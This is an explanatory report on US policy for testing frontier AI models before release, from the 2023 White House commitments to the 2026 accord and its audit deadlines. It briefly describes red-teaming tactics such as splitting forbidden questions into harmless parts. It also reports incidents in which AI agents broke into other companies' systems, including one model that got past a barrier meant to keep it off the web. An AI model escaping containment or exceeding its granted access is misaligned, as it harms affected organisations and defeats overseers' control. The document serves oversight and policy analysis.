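# From voluntary red-teaming commitments to mandated AI testing in the United States

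## Testing AI models before release, and four ways a government can ask for it

Pre-deployment testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses before its developer releases it to customers or the public. It became a subject of US federal policy in July 2023, when seven AI companies promised the White House to test their most powerful models for hazards such as help with biological weapons. Two administrations, members of Congress and several states have since tried other ways to get models tested. As of early December 2026, testing is still voluntary at the federal level, though some state laws and bills in Congress move toward mandating it.

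The policies concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. Each document defines the frontier differently. The companies' 2023 promises covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the amount of computation in training, with an interim threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses hacking ability and leaves the National Security Agency to set the threshold in secret. The order gives no detail on how the agency will do so (Breaking Defense, 2026). A small model that was unusually good at breaking into computers could meet President Trump's threshold without meeting President Biden's.

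### What a test involves

Testers measure models and attack them. To measure a model, a tester gives it a fixed series of tasks, such as finding the flaws in a hundred pieces of software, and counts the successes. Attacking a model, called red-teaming, is less orderly. The tester tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and might pose as a researcher or break a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defines red-teaming broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system."

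The developer's own staff usually test first. In the 2023 commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies also promised to draw on independent experts. The government has since begun testing models too, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no power to compel a test and works under agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. That helps with questions about weapons, because a company's testers may lack the clearance to know which answers are dangerous.

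Most of the policy concerns three dangers. For biological weapons, testers check whether the model enables untrained people to design, obtain or use a weapon when they could not have done so alone. For cyberattacks, they check whether it can find software weaknesses and write code to exploit them. The third danger is loss of control, in which a model deceives its overseers, copies itself to other computers or otherwise escapes supervision. The 2023 commitments also covered bias and discrimination.

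A high score on a hacking test is not always a fault, as the companies noted in 2023, because defenders need the same skill. But hacking became a leading concern of federal policy in April 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited the release of its Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials and helped bring about the June order. The review under that order selects models only by their cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was capable in biology but not in hacking.

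How much testers can learn depends on their access. Testers who use the public interface get the same refusals as any customer. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have answered without it. To find that out, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which developers frequently give CAISI. Executive Order 14110 also separated a model's abilities from its safeguards, counting a model with dangerous abilities as dangerous even if its developer sold it with safeguards in place.

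Internal records show, for example, what data went into the model and which tests the company ran but left out of its public report. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that companies that join the 2026 review may face questions about their training data, their model's design and their own red-teaming results. It also warns that the review period might be too short to identify the risks.

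### Four instruments, from a promise to a permit

Three federal agencies appear throughout this history. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and houses CAISI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls, which can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

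A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. The company runs the tests, the government learns what the company publishes or hands over, and only the company can stop a release. Examples include the 2023 commitments and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signers of the 2026 commitment as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump.

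The review under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials settled the detailed terms in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). They had not published the terms as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge whether anyone was following them.

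A government request can put pressure on a company even when it isn't legally binding. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. At the time, Anthropic was under a binding order from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI had reason to think it could receive one too.

A reporting duty requires a company to tell the government about a model and any test results, but doesn't require it to run tests. Executive Order 14110 created such a duty, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Companies had to report their training plans, their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to report results only from tests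 they had chosen to run. A reporting duty gives the government information from every company above the threshold, including those that would never have volunteered it, but leaves the decision to release a model with the company.

A testing mandate legally requires a company to test a model or let someone else test it. Lawmakers decide which dangers the tests must cover, and an agency or court can penalize a company that skips the tests. The government learns the results only if the law also lets it see them or do the testing itself. Under a testing mandate alone, a company that has completed the tests may still release a model that did badly.

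Congress has passed no such law for frontier models. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service raised the question for Congress and cited one bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent evaluations and government-set safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, followed in October with a framework that includes a federal testing role (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

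States have gone further than Congress. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). How long these laws last depends partly on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject. In December 2025, President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI rules, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

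Licensing, the strongest of the four instruments, bars a developer from building or releasing a model without government permission. Lawyers call permission for a single release preclearance. The company applies, the agency requests any information it needs, and the agency can stop the release by refusing permission or delaying its decision. The United States has no general licensing requirement of this kind. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump wrote that nothing in the section on model review should be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

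Ten days after that order, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department came close to licensing AI models through export law. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted 18 days and blocked access worldwide. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the requirement on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The measure established that the government could take a model off the market with a letter, but it was not a rule about testing before release, because it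 applied to one company and took Fable 5 away from people who were already using it.

### One model under each instrument

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model called Larch, using twice as much computation as President Biden's threshold, and plans to start selling it in six weeks. Alder's staff have found that Larch, with its safeguards off, can break into hospital computer systems without human help. They have not tested whether it can help someone make biological weapons. Alder's managers want to start selling it on schedule.

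| Instrument | What Alder must do | What the government knows | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing by law; if it promised a biological test, it can break the promise without a legal penalty | Whatever Alder shares or publishes, plus CAISI's findings if Alder lets CAISI test | Alder |
| Reporting duty | Report the hacking result and its security measures | That Larch exists and can hack hospitals; nothing about biology | Alder |
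| Testing mandate covering both dangers | Run the biological test or admit an outside tester | Both results, if the law gives it a right to them | Alder, once the tests are complete |
| Licence | Apply, and meet the agency's conditions | Whatever the agency asks for | The agency |

The missing biological test shows how a reporting duty differs from a testing mandate. Under a reporting duty alone, the less Alder tests, the less it has to disclose, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise against testing. A mandate removes that reason. The hacking result shows how a mandate differs from a licence. Under a mandate, Alder may sell a model that it knows can break into hospital computer systems. Customers, insurers and courts might make it regret the sale, but no official has to approve it. Under a licence, an official has to approve the sale, and even a harmless model has to wait for that approval.

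### Where an audit fits

An audit is an outside check that a company follows its own safety rules or the law. It can accompany any of the four instruments and may or may not include testing the model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that, under the 2026 accord, each company will work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether its internal controls work, and a committee of its board will evaluate the auditor's reports. An auditor could do this using only documents and interviews. If Alder's rules require a hacking test and a manager's signature, Alder passes the audit by having both, regardless of the test's results.

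Advocates who call for audits often mean something closer to testing. In their letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for mandatory, independent auditing of the models themselves. An audit clause in a bill therefore amounts to a testing mandate only if it requires the auditor to run the model.

### Separate proposals from the start

Licensing and testing were already separate proposals before the White House commitments of July 2023. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on April 17, Luke Muehlhauser (2023) listed policies he thought would reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and sat on Anthropic's board. His fourth idea was "Track and require a license to develop frontier AI models." His sixth was to require "extra-stringent safety testing and evaluation" of those models,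 some of it by an independent auditor.

Muehlhauser argued that a licence would let the government see who was developing dangerous models and give it more control over their spread. Without it, he thought, other rules, such as requirements to protect models from theft, would be hard to enforce. He gave no separate argument for testing and only cited the published safety report on GPT-4 as an illustration. A developer would need the licence before training a model, while testing requires a model to test, so a legislature could adopt either one alone. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in 2026 was closer to Muehlhauser's first idea, export controls on frontier models, than to his fourth.

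Muehlhauser wrote that the opinions in his list were tentative and his own, not those of Open Philanthropy or Anthropic. He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough to put into effect immediately. He claimed no originality for any of them, which suggests that the distinction between licensing and testing was older than his list.

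### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | Seven AI companies make the 2023 commitments at the White House |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which creates a reporting duty |
| August 2024 | The AI Safety Institute, a new testing office at NIST, signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
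| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute CAISI |
| December 2025 | President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI rules |
| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress recommendations for AI legislation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview |
| May 5, 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary review |
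| June 4, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill proposes three years of preemption |
| June 12, 2026 | The Commerce Department requires an export licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
| June 30, 2026 | The Commerce Department drops the licence requirement |
| Early August 2026 | The administration finalizes the terms of the voluntary review |
| September 15, 2026 | Axios reports that Hawley and Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on their AI bill |
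| September 16, 2026 | Advocacy groups ask the Senate for mandatory, independent evaluations |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump and six companies sign the 2026 accord |
| October 7, 2026 | Cantwell releases a framework with a federal testing role |
| Early December 2026 | Federal pre-release testing is still voluntary |

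## Voluntary testing pledges of 2023 and 2026 and how they were kept

In July 2023 and again in September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies promised at the White House to check their own models for danger. Both times, supporters argued that the promises could take effect at once. The White House text said the companies were taking on the 2023 commitments "immediately." A bill would first have had to pass Congress, and then an agency would have had to write rules.

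Voluntary commitments also leave room for testing methods to change. In 2023 nobody had a settled way to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities, and the text of the commitments described such evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry." A law that specified a test that summer might have required every company to use a poor one. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point in 2026. Duball reports that Johnson considered an earlier House AI task force's legislative ideas obsolete, partly because the technology had moved on. President Trump's argument was about expertise; he told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

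Even critics of the pledges see some merit in making them voluntary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. A company that operates in several countries can also follow one set of practices under different legal systems.

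In 2023 the Biden administration also argued that the pledges were an interim step toward regulation. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would take new laws and enforcement. On this view, the pledges only had to cover the years until a law passed, so they did not have to be as good as one. The 2026 accord is less firmly tied to legislation. Its signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and according to Duball, President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

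Supporters can also cite OpenAI, which Rugaber and colleagues report halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026, the day before the accord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model." No law required the company to halt the rollout, and it is hard to tell whether any promise to the White House influenced the decision.

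### What the companies promised in 2023

The first seven signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the first of eight commitments, they promised to develop a red-teaming regime, using independent experts as well as their own staff, "for all major public releases of new models within scope." They also promised to advance the science of testing.

They agreed to give significant attention to five kinds of risk:

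- help with designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software weaknesses
- the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools, including physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- harms to society such as bias and discrimination

The sixth commitment was to publish a report on each significant new release within scope, covering the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could leave out details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The remaining commitments dealt with sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, labelling AI-generated sound and images, studying social harms, and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

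The red-teaming commitment is most naturally read as a promise to test models before release, although it does not contain the word "before." The White House's introduction does, in a sentence about companies' duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. The sixth commitment also refers to adversarial testing that evaluates a model's "fitness for deployment," which would make little sense after deployment. The companies did not promise to hold back a model that did badly, and they set no level of danger that would count as doing badly.

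The scope of the commitments was a bigger limit. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier," and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies did not say whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each later release. Suppose a company released a model in 2025 that was better than GPT-4 but worse than a rival's newest. The company had promised to test that model if the frontier was fixed at July 2023, but not if the frontier moved with the industry. Under the second reading, these commitments would have applied only to the market leader at any given time.

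The White House changed the scope in September 2023, when eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. According to Wang and colleagues, new models were now compared with the most advanced model the company itself had produced. This suited firms that might never lead the industry, since each had to test any model that surpassed its own previous best. The pledge still left out new models that were weaker overall than the company's best, even if they were unusually capable at chemistry or hacking. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence.

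The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models, so by their own terms the commitments remain in effect at the federal level. They did not depend on Executive Order 14110, so President Trump's revocation of that order did not end them. The text does not specify whether a state law could end them.

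### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

Three weeks after the first signing, members of the public tested language models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hackers' convention held each August in Las Vegas. Each participant had 50 minutes on a laptop set up by the organizers to try to get unwanted output from the models, without knowing which company had made which model. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped run the event, counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

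The White House had announced the event in May, before there were any commitments, but many of the same companies took part in both. Of the eight that supplied models for the event, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed the commitments in July, Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI signed in September, and Hugging Face never signed.

The DEF CON event was suited to finding failures that any customer might run into, such as a confident falsehood or a leaked secret, because thousands of people will try things that a small team of specialists would not. It was poorly suited to finding the worst dangers named in the commitments. Fifty minutes is too short to establish whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and a convention hall is an unsuitable place to test for it. No company had made a release depend on the results. The companies let strangers attack their models in public, which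 is some evidence of good faith but not evidence that they tested each new model before selling it.

### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether the companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the companies' own wording and applied them to all 16 signers, for a total of 480 judgments. A company got a point if the researchers found a public document from the company showing that it had done what the indicator described. They gathered evidence through December 31, 2024, by reading company papers, policies and blog posts and using an AI search tool to find more. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analysis.

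The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. Apple had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which may explain part of its low score.

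The companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero, however, means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments did not require companies to show the public what they had done. A company with excellent protection for its weights might keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. Other companies may have shared information with the government that they were not free to publish. The researchers defend their method by arguing that these were prominent public promises from companies that profess to support transparency, and that most could reveal more without harming their security or profits. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but a low score does not prove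 that a company broke its promise.

The overall scores are also a weak measure of testing. Only three of the 30 indicators concern red-teaming: whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether it covered the listed risks. Two more concern the publication of safety evaluations and adversarial test results. A company could therefore have scored 83% with no evidence of testing, by doing well on matters such as watermarks, privacy and education. Points for red-teaming show only that the activity was documented, not how hard the testers tried, how long they had, or whether anyone changed the model afterwards.

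The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Companies already had commercial reasons to test their models, and OpenAI might have scored just as well without the White House pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signers publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

A scorecard based on public documents can miss a great deal, as later reporting about OpenAI, the top scorer, shows. According to Duball, *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Researchers relying on OpenAI's own publications could not have known this, and the 2023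 commitments gave outsiders no right to ask about it.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments as well as the companies. The wording was often so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping a promise. Companies in very different businesses signed the same text, so some that mostly didn't develop models promised to protect model weights. Nobody set up a way to monitor progress or report it to the public. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that sign them, and allow the public to verify the results.

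### The accord of September 2026

*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the next White House pledge while talking to Speaker Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft, and Huang helped win support for it. Administration officials helped shape the text. About a week after the dinner, on September 29, executives agreed to the pledge over lunch at the White House.

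The administration was under pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier in September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

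The document is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is shorter than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company agrees to set up four "layers of controls and audits," which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

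The first layer is a set of internal controls that track what a company's models can do and how well aligned they are, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, both during training and in use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems. For the third, the company hires an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." The fourth is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

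The signers also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump signed alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang, and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Of the six companies, only xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments.

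Microsoft and Amazon, both among the original seven companies in 2023, did not join. Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch but did not sign.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution." The accord includes no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks a public promise can in principle still face a claim that it deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and, as Duball pointed out, left out the Federal Trade Commission.

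Zuckerberg presented the accord as a way to give customers and the public confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He also called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to." That may help explain its brevity, since rivals can agree more easily on a short text. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei was more guarded and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

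Outside experts disagreed about the accord's value. Rugaber and colleagues quote two computer scientists at the University of Southern California. Shri Narayanan thought the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

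The signers were already doing some of what they promised. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that leading developers already had controls to stop their models from attacking other systems, but that these sometimes failed. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web. For these companies, the provisions that have other people check the controls are the most likely to change anything.

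### The deadlines of December 2026

The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

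Outsiders should be able to tell by early January whether each company has named an auditor and published a plan. For most of the 2023 commitments, no one could tell after six months whether companies had kept them. The later steps have looser timing. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on December 31 would have one month before the board committee is due to meet, so there may be little outside evidence for the first review of compliance.

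The standards are also internal, so unless the companies' regular meetings produce common ones, each auditor may be checking a company against rules that company wrote.

### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Six companies and President Trump |
| Models covered | Those more powerful overall than any then released; for later signers, than the company's own best | "Frontier models" |
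| Method | Red-teaming | Internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment |
| Timing | For each major public release | During training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; use of tools and physical systems; self-copying; bias and discrimination | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
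| Role of outsiders | Help to attack the model | Assess whether the controls work |
| If a company finds a problem | Publish significant limitations | Fix it |
| Published results | Safety evaluations and adversarial test results | None promised in the four layers |
| Oversight within the company | No specific body | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Link to regulation | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | Codifying the steps "may make sense" over time |
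| Legal penalty | None | None |

The 2026 accord does not clearly commit companies to testing models before release. A company that monitors a model's capabilities "during training" will presumably run some tests before releasing it, but none of the accord's four layers requires a particular test by then, and none mentions red-teaming. A company could comply by running automated checks throughout training and leaving its hardest tests until after release. In 2023 the companies had at least tied red-teaming to each major release.

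The external audit does not fill this gap, because it can rely on documents and interviews alone. The accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator," so some companies may choose specialists who run the model. Even so, those specialists would assess whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe to release.

The accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on other points. The 2023 commitments concerned public releases and so barely covered models still in training or used only in-house. The 2026 break-ins happened while companies were testing models, some of them unreleased. The accord's promise to monitor models during training covers that period, and its clause about hacking in unintended ways addresses the break-ins directly. Its signers also promised to fix the problems they found, which the 2023 signers had not explicitly done, and made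 named bodies inside each company responsible for seeing that this happened.

The 2026 accord meets only some of the recommendations that Wang and colleagues made in 2025. It suits its signers better than the 2023 text, which covered companies as different as OpenAI and Adobe. It is hardly more precise, since "robust" controls and an "independent" auditor could mean many things. It is also harder for the public to verify, because the reports go to the board and the companies have not promised to publish them. A researcher who repeated the 2025 study on the accord could establish that a company had a team, an auditor and a committee, but might find nothing about what they learned.

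### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signers have separately given outsiders access on terms more specific than any in the accord. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

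OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments," which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies deceptive behavior in models, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways of examining how models work. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

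These arrangements address a general weakness of the 2023 commitments, which left outsiders to take a company's word for what it had done. A resident evaluator can look at internal records, question staff and notice a test that the company ran but never reported. A resident evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the staff concerns about security before a newspaper did, if the agreed scope had covered them.

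Assessors' right to publish matters as much as their access. Redacting a weapon recipe or a customer's data is easier to justify than redacting something embarrassing, but readers cannot always tell which kind of information was removed. For an unreleased model, a delay can matter more than a redaction, because a warning published after launch comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, so an assessor may refuse, though one that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

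Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners act with the government's authority, and a bank cannot send them away or refuse them its records. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can report a dangerous model but cannot stop the company from releasing it.

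## Reporting test results to the government under Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It went further than voluntary arrangements by directing the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report to the government, but it left decisions about release to the companies.

The argument for a reporting duty is that it gives the government time to prepare for a powerful model, which a company may know is coming months before anyone else does. The government can find testers with the right security clearances, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, and question the company while there is still time to make changes. It can do this without deciding whether the model is safe, which few officials were equipped to judge in 2023. Companies do not need official approval to launch, so an agency that asks for the wrong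 information wastes a company's time but does not keep a useful product off the market.

Confidentiality strengthens the case. A confidential report lets officials examine how a company protects its model weights without showing thieves the same details.

The reporting provisions set no safety standard and gave nobody the power to stop a release. An official who read that a model could help someone make a pathogen could still alert other agencies or put pressure on the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected the reports for the Commerce Department, called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability," but reports alone could not ensure that.

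### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set out the reporting duty. It applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to be good at them. Its examples of these risks were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

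These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- any current or planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- how finished models performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to make them safer

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models of their own. A cluster is a group of machines linked to work on one task.

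Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be useful for hacking. President Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for this part, and on a different law for the other reports.

### Reports of tests, but no order to test

The order required companies to report tests but did not itself require them to run any. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to provide information, reports or records. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, these had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

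Some lawyers read the order as requiring companies to run tests as well as report results. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) states that the order "requires red-teaming and the reporting of information to the federal government." One clause gives this reading some support. Once NIST had issued its guidance, companies were to report how their models had performed in red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST," which assumes that they would have run such tests. An agency intent on enforcement might have treated a report without red-teaming results as a violation.

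The rest of the order, however, suggests that section 4.2 did not require safety evaluations. The order directed NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-teaming. Section 4.4 directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including "requirements for safety evaluations." President Biden is unlikely to have sought advice on such requirements if section 4.2 had already imposed them. When the Commerce Department drafted a permanent reporting rule in 2024, its list of what companies must report referred only to "relevant AI red-team testing" and did not mention NIST's guidance.

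Although the order gave officials no power to require a test, a reporting duty could still encourage testing. If officials can ask follow-up questions, they can ask why a company has no biological test results, and its managers may prefer running the test to explaining why they haven't.

### Which models and clusters counted

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, and a company cannot be sure of that before training it. The amount of computation is easier to predict, because the company has to plan and pay for it. President Biden therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and, until then, to use these:

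| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition. Biological sequence data includes the genetic code of viruses and the make-up of proteins. The threshold for models trained on this data was a thousand times lower than the general threshold. The order gives no reason, but specialized biology models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and what they learn can relate more directly to how a pathogen works.

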